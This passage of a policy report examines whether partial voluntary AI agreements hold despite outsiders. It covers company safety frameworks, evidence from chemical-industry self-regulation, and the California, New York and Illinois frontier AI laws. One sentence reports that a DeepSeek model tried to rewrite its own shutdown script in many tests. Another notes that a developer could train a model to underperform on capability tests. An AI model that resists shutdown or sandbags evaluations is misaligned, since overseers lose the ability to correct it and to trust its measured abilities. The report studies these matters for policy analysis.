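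Most of the job losses came too early for AI to have caused them. At the end of 2024, the best video generators on sale made silent clips of a few seconds, which couldn't replace an actor with lines. The larger cause was that studios ordered less. They had spent heavily to win subscribers for their streaming services, then cut back when investors began asking for profits. The number of scripted series in the United States fell from about 600 in 2022 to 516 in 2023, a year when strikes also stopped most production for months.

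Some of the remaining work went abroad for reasons unrelated to AI. Britain, Canada, Hungary and other countries refund part of what a producer spends there, and their crews often cost less. California more than doubled its annual tax credits in 2025, to $750 million, to win productions back. Tax credits don't explain everything, though. Georgia has one of the most generous schemes in the United States, but film producers' spending there fell from $4.4 billion in the 2022 financial year to $2.3 billion in 2025. The state lost work both to the general cutback and to Britain, where Marvel moved several of its films.

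A studio that shoots in London still owes union terms to the SAG-AFTRA members it brings along, and British actors usually work under contracts negotiated by their own union, Equity. The studio therefore hasn't escaped the AI clauses in the way an unsigned producer has. Counting its film as leakage from an AI agreement would confuse where people work with the rules on replacing them with AI.

There is much less direct evidence here. The actors' contract could have pushed Synthetics towards unsigned producers only if it had led the studios to use fewer of them. But the studios' use of Synthetics was still hypothetical this spring, and the contract is only months old. A few AI-made films have appeared outside the contract, but nobody counts the non-union productions that use generated performers or knows how many would otherwise have hired human actors.

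Better data should become available for signatory studios, because they have to notify SAG-AFTRA about each Synthetic. If the union published yearly totals, researchers could compare them with a sample of unsigned productions of similar length and budget. They would have to start with small parts, such as shopkeepers and passers-by. A fall in total employment could have many causes, but if the use of Synthetics in small parts rose only among unsigned producers, that would be hard to explain by other factors, such as Hungary's tax credits.

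The table ranks the cases from the strongest evidence of displacement to the weakest.

| Case | Did those under the restriction do less? | Did outsiders do more? | Would outsiders have done more anyway? | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai's models of real people | Yes, it deleted at least 50,000 | Yes, over 5,000 copies appeared on Hugging Face | Very unlikely for these copies | Strong for the files, weak for how much people use them |
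| Deepfake forums after MrDeepfakes closed | Yes, the site shut down | Yes, on all three websites studied | Probably in part, because tools improved | Moderate, and the cause was a closure and a law |
| American companies using Chinese models | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, mainly because of price and ease of customising | Weak, though switching is clearly easy |
| Hollywood and unsigned producers | Unknown | A few films, but no count | Unknown | None so far |
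| Chinese short dramas | There were no signatories | Yes, on a very large scale | Yes | Not a test, because there was no agreement |

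## Have partial agreements changed what outsiders and signatories regard as normal?

Saying that an agreement has changed norms can mean that signatories keep their word, that outsiders copy them, or that buyers and the public now expect the practice from everyone. Any of these can happen without the others. AI companies have published evidence of keeping about half of their 2023 promises to the White House, but nobody has shown that they did so because of the promises. Hardly any outsiders wrote safety frameworks until late 2026, when leading Chinese developers began to limit which weights they would publish. The rule that a company must ask before copying a performer has spread further, even to places where no union contract requires it.

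### Have AI companies kept their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge. They divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses, and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

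The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues report that the average there was 17% and that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
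| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Other signatories | 10 | 41% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Its six members are the companies that signed in July 2023, except the start-up Inflection, which scored 37%. The gap between early and late signatories is therefore nearly the same as the gap between forum members and everyone else, and both mostly separate the biggest model developers from the rest.

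Those developers had safety teams and published research before they promised anything. OpenAI, for example, brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 and described the results in March 2023, four months before it signed. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the first group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better. To isolate the effect of signing, a researcher would need scores from before the pledge and scores for similar companies that never signed:

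Effect of signing = signatories' improvement − similar outsiders' improvement

If signatories rose from 40% to 70% while similar outsiders rose from 30% to 50%, signing would account for 10 points of the signatories' 30-point rise. This would understate the effect if the outsiders improved by copying the signatories.

The scores also measure what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that scored zero on protecting its weights may protect them well and have good reason not to explain how. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting abuse on its platforms. Every company got credit for reporting what its models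 can do, but would probably have reported that anyway to sell the models.

### The chemical industry's experience

Researchers have better data on Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association launched in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no pollution targets, so each firm chose its own, much as AI companies choose their own danger thresholds. Firms also assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes.

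American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so outsiders can check the results. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then compared each plant's releases with the amount they estimated for a plant of its size and products.

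Firms that joined were already dirtier than similar firms, and they then improved no faster than non-members. In one comparison they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. However, that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have influenced outsiders more than members, perhaps because it drew attention to firms that hadn't joined. If so, comparing the two groups makes a successful programme look like a failure. Lenox later gave a simpler explanation in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), attributing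 the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

Firms that find it hard to cut pollution may be more likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Firms join as a whole, so pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. They used such differences to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all plants, so joining cancelled three to four years of progress.

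That estimate depends on the assumption that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the firm's other plants. The size of the effect also differs in an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. That version found no average reduction, and increases of 7% to 9% in some tests. Neither version found the improvement the programme promised.

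The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the figure was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still saved an estimated $180 million a year. Members may have taken accidents more seriously than pollution because an explosion can destroy the firm's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. By the same reasoning, an AI company would be more likely to keep a promise to secure its unreleased weights than one to prevent harm to strangers.

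In 2005, the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either. This is discouraging for the AI companies' Joint Commitment, which relies heavily on auditors. A certifier can confirm that a firm has the right procedures without checking how much it pollutes, and an AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company has safety procedures without checking whether they work.

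Responsible Care still spread widely. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, and electricity and paper companies had copied the idea. Investors seem to have noticed too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. So other industries and investors were already taking the programme seriously by the time researchers found that members' pollution was falling no faster than non-members'.

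The comparison with AI has limits. Most firms outside Responsible Care were small American companies under the same environmental laws as the members, and none could copy a rival's plant the way an AI company can download an open model. The outsiders in AI include some of the world's best developers, and a single one can supply everyone else. AI companies also don't have to file anything like the chemical industry's emissions reports, so researchers can't yet run the same tests on them.

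### Who has written a safety framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks when companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks, nine of which published theirs after Seoul. This is some evidence that the pledge changed what signatories do, although the EU's code and a California law were by then also pushing companies to write frameworks.

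METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so METR's lists contain no example of a company that wrote a framework without having promised to. Of the twenty signatories (the original sixteen and four that joined later), six had published no framework, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

The frameworks are most alike in the promises that leave decisions to the company. All twelve describe measures against misuse, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nine give conditions for holding back a finished model. Eight gave conditions for halting development, though several companies weakened those in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the frameworks differ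 in how often companies test, how much margin they leave before a threshold, and whether they would delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it. Companies have come to share a format and a list of dangers, mainly biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research, but they have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

METR doesn't count how many of the twelve companies release open weights, but at least nine had done so for a language model by the end of 2025, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, so a company can have a framework and still publish weights. In 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, which CFG saw as a sign that testing before release was becoming normal for open models too. But OpenAI was a signatory, and most of these companies kept their best models closed. The developers of the strongest open models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba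 and Moonshot, had neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework.

### Chinese developers in late 2026

In October 2026, Moonshot announced it had deliberately made its new open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It removed material about hacking from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept material on general programming. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Unlike a trained refusal, this kind of safeguard is hard for users to undo.

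DeepSeek followed on 3 December with a written policy. It will now approve each model separately for its own online service and for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. Before publishing weights, it will test the model without the filters on its own service, because people who download the model won't have them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how the company will then sort models by comparing them with what already exists, separately for hacking, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

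- DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model.
- If the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek has to do further analysis, reduce the risks and approve the release.
- If the model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can't publish the weights without documented evidence that it is safely below the company's "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes.

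The threshold for special approval rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model. If Moonshot released a model that was better at hacking in March, a DeepSeek model that needed special approval in February would no longer need it. Western frameworks have a similar weakness in their clauses about rivals' releases. Comparing a model with those already available makes sense for a single release, since a model that adds nothing new adds little danger. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

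DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry's domestic safety commitments in 2024, so it isn't a complete outsider, but the new policy goes further than those commitments.

Western pledges may have had little to do with either decision. A week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. A company that publishes weights worldwide might reasonably worry about such a rule. But observers had been predicting a Chinese crackdown since January 2025, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out in August that open releases had continued. Developers may also have become more careful because their models had become more dangerous.

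Those pressures could explain why the companies acted, but not why DeepSeek's policy resembles the Western frameworks in its risk categories, capability tiers and tests before release. DeepSeek took its categories of red lines from a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters, and in 12% with them. The Western pledges may therefore have influenced what DeepSeek's policy contains more than the decision to adopt one. It is too early to say whether DeepSeek will follow its policy when that means withholding a model its competitors would publish.

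### Have union terms spread?

SAG-AFTRA's rules on consent and pay for digital replicas have spread through most of its contracts. Film studios accepted them in 2023, record companies in 2024, and advertisers and video game companies in 2025. But the same union negotiated all of these contracts, and the game companies agreed only after a long strike, so they probably didn't regard the terms as normal. Payment for Synthetics hasn't spread in the same way. Advertisers accepted it in 2025, but film studios refused it a year later.

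Unions abroad have made similar demands, with mixed results. In Germany, film producers and two unions agreed in 2025 that producers must get an actor's consent to make a digital replica and must pay for using it. British actors were still fighting for AI protections that December, when 99% of those who voted in a ballot held by their union, Equity, said they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set.

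Companies with no union contract are a better test. In October 2025, users of OpenAI's video service Sora 2 made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. It also issued a joint statement with him, the union and several talent agencies supporting performers' right to consent. The actors' contract didn't require any of this, though OpenAI could tighten the safeguards only because Sora 2 was a closed service.

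The union may not deserve much of the credit for the consent rule, because many people already thought it wrong to copy someone without asking, and many places had laws against some forms of it. Even China's broadcasting regulator, which faces no such union, has promised to act against unauthorised copies. Wider adoption of limits on invented performers would be stronger evidence of the union's influence, since few people had an opinion about such limits before the unions raised the issue. But those limits have barely spread outside SAG-AFTRA's contracts.

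### What buyers ask for

Netflix, which is itself bound by the actors' contract, is the clearest example of a buyer passing on a signatory's rules. Its 2025 guidance on generative AI gives its production partners a commercial reason to follow part of the union's policy.

Buyers of language models seem to care much less about safety frameworks. American companies adopted Chinese open-weight models while most of those models' developers had no framework. A customer-service company has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because neither it nor its customers would bear much of the harm. Banks and hospitals may ask more questions, but mostly about their own data and liability.

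## Have partial agreements led to binding law?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois are based on AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks. Several states have also adopted SAG-AFTRA's consent rules for digital replicas, with some passages copied almost word for word. But legislators mostly copied duties that signatories had already accepted, and the safety laws apply to few of the people who use open models.

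Seven companies signed the White House pledge in 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether the pledge would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Economists have a theory to explain how each outcome could happen.

### Why firms volunteer

Under the template theory, voluntary agreements lead to binding law because legislators can adopt rules that firms have already tried, and because signatories want their rivals to bear the same costs. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where federal regulators built on safety standards that airlines had adopted through industry associations. A common practice can also acquire legal force without a new statute, because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent.

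In the deterrence theory, firms volunteer so that no law comes. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that campaigning for a law costs people time and money. They campaign only if

B(law) − B(voluntary) > F

where B is the benefit to the public and F is the cost of the campaign. Firms can therefore prevent a law by volunteering just enough to make the campaign not worth the trouble. In data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups.

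Suppose a law would require ten units of restraint from firms, each worth 1 to the public, and a campaign to pass it would cost 4. If firms volunteer six units, the law would add only four more. Those are worth no more than the campaign would cost, so nobody gains by campaigning, and the firms avoid four units of restraint.

Outsiders change this calculation. If they take up 40% of what firms give up, six volunteered units are worth only 3.6. A law that also bound the outsiders would still be worth 10, and firms would have to volunteer all ten units to prevent it. But if the law didn't bind the outsiders either, it would be worth only 6, and firms could prevent it by volunteering about three and a third units. Firms therefore need to volunteer the least to prevent a law when everyone expects outsiders to escape it.

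If the template theory is right, laws should reuse the wording of agreements, and signatories should lobby for those laws. If the deterrence theory is right, signatories should oppose binding rules and offer their own promises as a substitute. Innes and Sam (2008) list both motives among the reasons firms volunteer to pollute less, and a firm can have both, as when it supports a mild law to prevent a strict one. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, adds that governments may settle for a voluntary deal because opponents have blocked anything stronger. In that case the deal neither causes nor prevents a law.

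### What three states copied

California's legislators acknowledged that SB 53 built on developers' voluntary practices. The bill's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported enough, so reporting had to become mandatory. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost word for word. *What They Are Saying*, published by the office of SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

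| Duty | Company frameworks in 2025 | California, in force since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Twelve companies had | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Nine of the twelve | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Company describes its own |
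| Halt development if a model is too dangerous | Eight of the twelve | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Report serious incidents | Voluntary | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, in the May 2026 text |
| Hire an independent auditor | Voluntary | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The required contents of a framework closely follow what companies were already publishing, including thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks.

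California's main addition was enforcement. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The state also protects employees who report dangers and requires regular confidential summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally. New York added a shorter deadline for incident reports, a register of large developers and a new office that those developers pay for. Illinois added audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the notable difference from the other two laws. The auditor must check whether the company complied with the framework rules, and under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other.

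Fining a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. The laws also let a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

The laws are stricter than some of the frameworks on one point. They don't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already get elsewhere, but "elsewhere" excludes other foundation models, the general-purpose models that AI products run on. A company therefore can't claim this exemption just because an open model already gives the same help.

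### Signatories on both sides

OpenAI signed the White House pledge in 2023 and opposed California's first attempt at a safety law a year later. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) set out the company's objections and repeated its support for federal regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had mixed feelings about the vetoed bill because he feared that its detailed testing rules would be "too rigid".

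The final version of SB 53, Wiener's second bill, left out some stricter provisions that had been proposed earlier. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, one draft would have required audits from 2030. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also mentions early proposals for a "kill switch".

Anthropic (2025) then endorsed SB 53 for the reasons the template theory predicts. It wrote that the bill would formalise what leading developers already did, and that without a law those developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

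OpenAI came closer to the deterrence theory when it proposed that a voluntary signature could replace a legal duty. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they signed the EU's general-purpose code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that conflicting state rules would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. OpenAI had earlier lobbied to weaken the same EU code, according to PYMNTS. California accepted a much narrower substitution, which lets developers follow federal rules on incident reports instead of the state's only if the state finds them at least as strict. An Illinois bill would have accepted both kinds of agreement, provided that the developer also had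 a suitable safety protocol.

Other signatories took less public positions. Project Liberty (2025) reported that most industry executives stayed neutral on SB 53, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reported that two trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. Google and Amazon belong to Chamber of Progress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A company can therefore avoid publicly opposing a bill while a trade group it funds lobbies against it. The Bloomberg Government article also described OpenAI, Meta and Google pressing the federal government to stop states from regulating AI.

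Lobbying also changed the New York law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that Hochul asked for a weaker bill after the technology industry lobbied. The final penalties are $1 million and $3 million, and California's wording replaced much of the original text.

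By the following spring, OpenAI had moved further. Both it and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement, before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Complying with a third law that resembles the first two adds little to a company's costs, and an audit requirement burdens all large rivals equally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because leading developers operate in all three states.

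The agreements probably did more to shape the laws' content than to get them passed. California's legislature had already passed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, so it wanted to regulate anyway. The frameworks then gave it a milder text that one signatory would support and few would openly oppose. Laws also influenced the agreements. Illinois required auditors in July 2026, more than two months before six companies promised at the White House to hire them.

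### Performers' rights

SAG-AFTRA had more to gain from a law than the AI companies did, because a law can bind producers that have no contract with the union. Its 2023 film and television contract requires a "reasonably specific description" of how a studio intends to use a performer's digital replica. California's AB 2602, which the union sponsored and Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, uses the same phrase.

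AB 2602 voids a contract term that lets an employer use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the term lacks such a description and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. This gives some non-union performers a protection that union members already had. New York passed a very similar law the same year. Under California's AB 1836, anyone who puts a replica of a dead performer in a film or recording without the heirs' permission can owe them at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. Both California laws took effect in January 2025.

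New York later borrowed the union's definition of an invented performer. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer". Both the law's definition and the one in the 2023 contract depend on whether the character is recognisable as an identifiable performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Another New York law, signed on the same day in December 2025, requires businesses to get the heirs' consent before using a dead person's likeness commercially.

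The 2023 contract wasn't the only source of these laws. New York had protected dead performers from some digital replicas since 2021, and Tennessee passed a law on imitated voices in March 2024 with strong support from the music industry. Legislators would probably have acted on replicas without the contract, but they might not have chosen the same words or addressed invented performers.

The NO FAKES Act would give people a national right to control replicas of their voice and likeness. It uses the "reasonably specific description" test too. Its supporters include the union, the record companies, OpenAI, YouTube and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios. The studios' support fits the template theory, because the union contract already requires them to ask for consent and their unsigned competitors often don't have to. But the bill is still not law. Senators introduced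 it in 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025 after the previous Congress ended. It will lapse again if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

Its 2025 text would also make companies liable for tools designed mainly to copy a specific person without permission. That could cover an add-on trained on one actress's face, like those Civitai deleted, but not a general video model such as Kandinsky. None of these laws stops a producer who hasn't signed an agreement from generating a shopkeeper who resembles no real person. New York would require the producer to disclose that the shopkeeper was AI-generated if the footage appeared in an advertisement, but not if it appeared in a film.

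### The EU's disinformation code

The EU has already brought a voluntary code into its legal system. In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, promising, among other things, to be more open about political advertising. The European Commission found the results patchy and asked for a stronger version, which 34 organisations signed in June 2022. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left in May 2023.

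By that time the EU had passed the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, whether or not they have signed anything. On 1 July 2025 the disinformation code became a code of conduct under the act. Signing is still voluntary, but large platforms that sign must pay for a yearly audit of how well they keep their promises, and regulators can use the code to judge whether a platform has done enough to reduce its risks.

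Twitter, now called X, still had to comply with the act after leaving the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for three violations of the act. Two concerned its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, which the code also covers.

However, the platforms gave up some of their promises before the code gained its new status. In early 2025 Google withdrew from the commitments on fact-checking, and other companies also dropped measures they had accepted in 2022. The deterrence theory would predict this once promises no longer prevent legislation. Platforms are also an easier case than AI, because the act's strictest duties apply to a couple of dozen companies with millions of European users. A platform that leaves Europe to avoid those duties loses its audience there, but Europeans can keep using an open model after its developer leaves.

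### Washington's voluntary route

In the United States, the federal government has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to turn the September pledge into laws or regulations, while Trump presented it as a way for companies to police themselves. A company might sign because it wants its rivals bound by the same audits, or because it hopes Congress will see no need for anything stronger.

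A federal law could also weaken the existing rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the companies that lobbied against state laws wanted a single national standard. If Congress enacted the September pledge and barred states from going further, companies might no longer have to publish frameworks and report incidents. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed inaction in Washington on politicians "captive to special interests", according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may write a stricter law, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

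A voluntary scheme can exist alongside compulsion, as it did in the United States in 2026. Trump's executive order of June called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice.

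The framework reportedly leaves out open models, and export controls don't easily fill that gap because American export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. The government used these controls, its strongest tool, against a company that had already withheld a model voluntarily, but they would be of little use against a developer that had published one. Outsiders can't judge the framework properly because, as The Information reported in November, the administration was refusing to release details.

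### Which developers the state laws cover

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A well-funded start-up with no product could train a frontier model and stay under the revenue threshold. California and New York would still require it to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's original bill instead covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, which would have included such a start-up's model.

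The computing threshold leaves a larger gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the laws do, California's duty to publish risk assessments didn't apply to most of the Claude models released in the law's first year. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it must provide a framework and risk reports only for models above the threshold.

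Anthropic had warned in its 2025 endorsement that the threshold might miss some powerful models. Open models can stay below it even more easily. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 3% of the threshold. A model of the same design would need

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 450 trillion tokens

of training data to reach it, or about 30 times as much as DeepSeek used. Newer open models are larger, but if developers can build a leading closed model below the threshold, they can presumably build one that trails it by six months below the threshold too.

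California's legislators expected this problem and wrote in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. That is difficult with a computing threshold because public estimates of the computing power behind Claude have usually been too high, as Kaplan noted. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to check, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

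### Foreign developers and downloaded copies

As written, the laws cover foreign companies. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts. A large Chinese developer with a model above the threshold would have to register with the state, and would owe $1,000 for each day it failed to register, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million, even if New York could collect it. A company with American customers or assets might pay, but Chinese developers with neither seem likely to ignore state laws, as Lehane predicted.

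The laws have even less effect on people who modify a model. Under the May amendment to the Illinois bill, the original developer is not the frontier developer of a version that an unrelated person has altered. The person who altered it becomes the frontier developer only if they meet the definition themselves. Someone who used 10²² operations to remove a model's refusals would have used a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so nobody would be responsible under the law for the altered version.

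New York leaves more responsibility with the original developer. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul expects that developers may report incidents involving versions of their models modified by unaffiliated people, and lets them explain how little they know. This is realistic because the developer of an open model can't see what its users do, but its reports may therefore add little to what the regulator could learn from the news.

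### Barring Chinese models

The two House committee chairs who reported on Chinese models in November would address the gap by restricting buyers, barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. For contractors, the proposal works like the rule that federally funded researchers buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. The government can set conditions for the companies it pays without needing power over Moonshot or Alibaba. But a business with no government contracts and no part in sensitive infrastructure could keep using the models, and so could anyone working at home.

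A ban on downloading or sharing Chinese models would cover those people, but it would face serious legal objections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might treat model weights differently because no one can read ideas in billions of numbers, but researchers do publish and study them. The president's emergency powers over foreign trade are also an uncertain basis for a ban. Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from those powers, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

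Congress could pass a ban itself, as it later did with TikTok. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, mainly because the app collected data about Americans. That reasoning would apply to a Chinese company's online chatbot. It is much weaker for a downloaded model, which can run on an American's own computer without sending data to China.

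## What has made partial agreements hold despite outsiders?

Partial agreements have usually held where outsiders needed something that members controlled, such as an export market, a distributor or a way to take payments. Someone running a downloaded model at home needs none of these. Most designs that have succeeded in other fields would therefore work much better on AI companies than on individuals.

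### Penalties for staying out

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have taken over the production that members gave up. The treaty therefore required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, a few years later, to stop selling to them. Members also had to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

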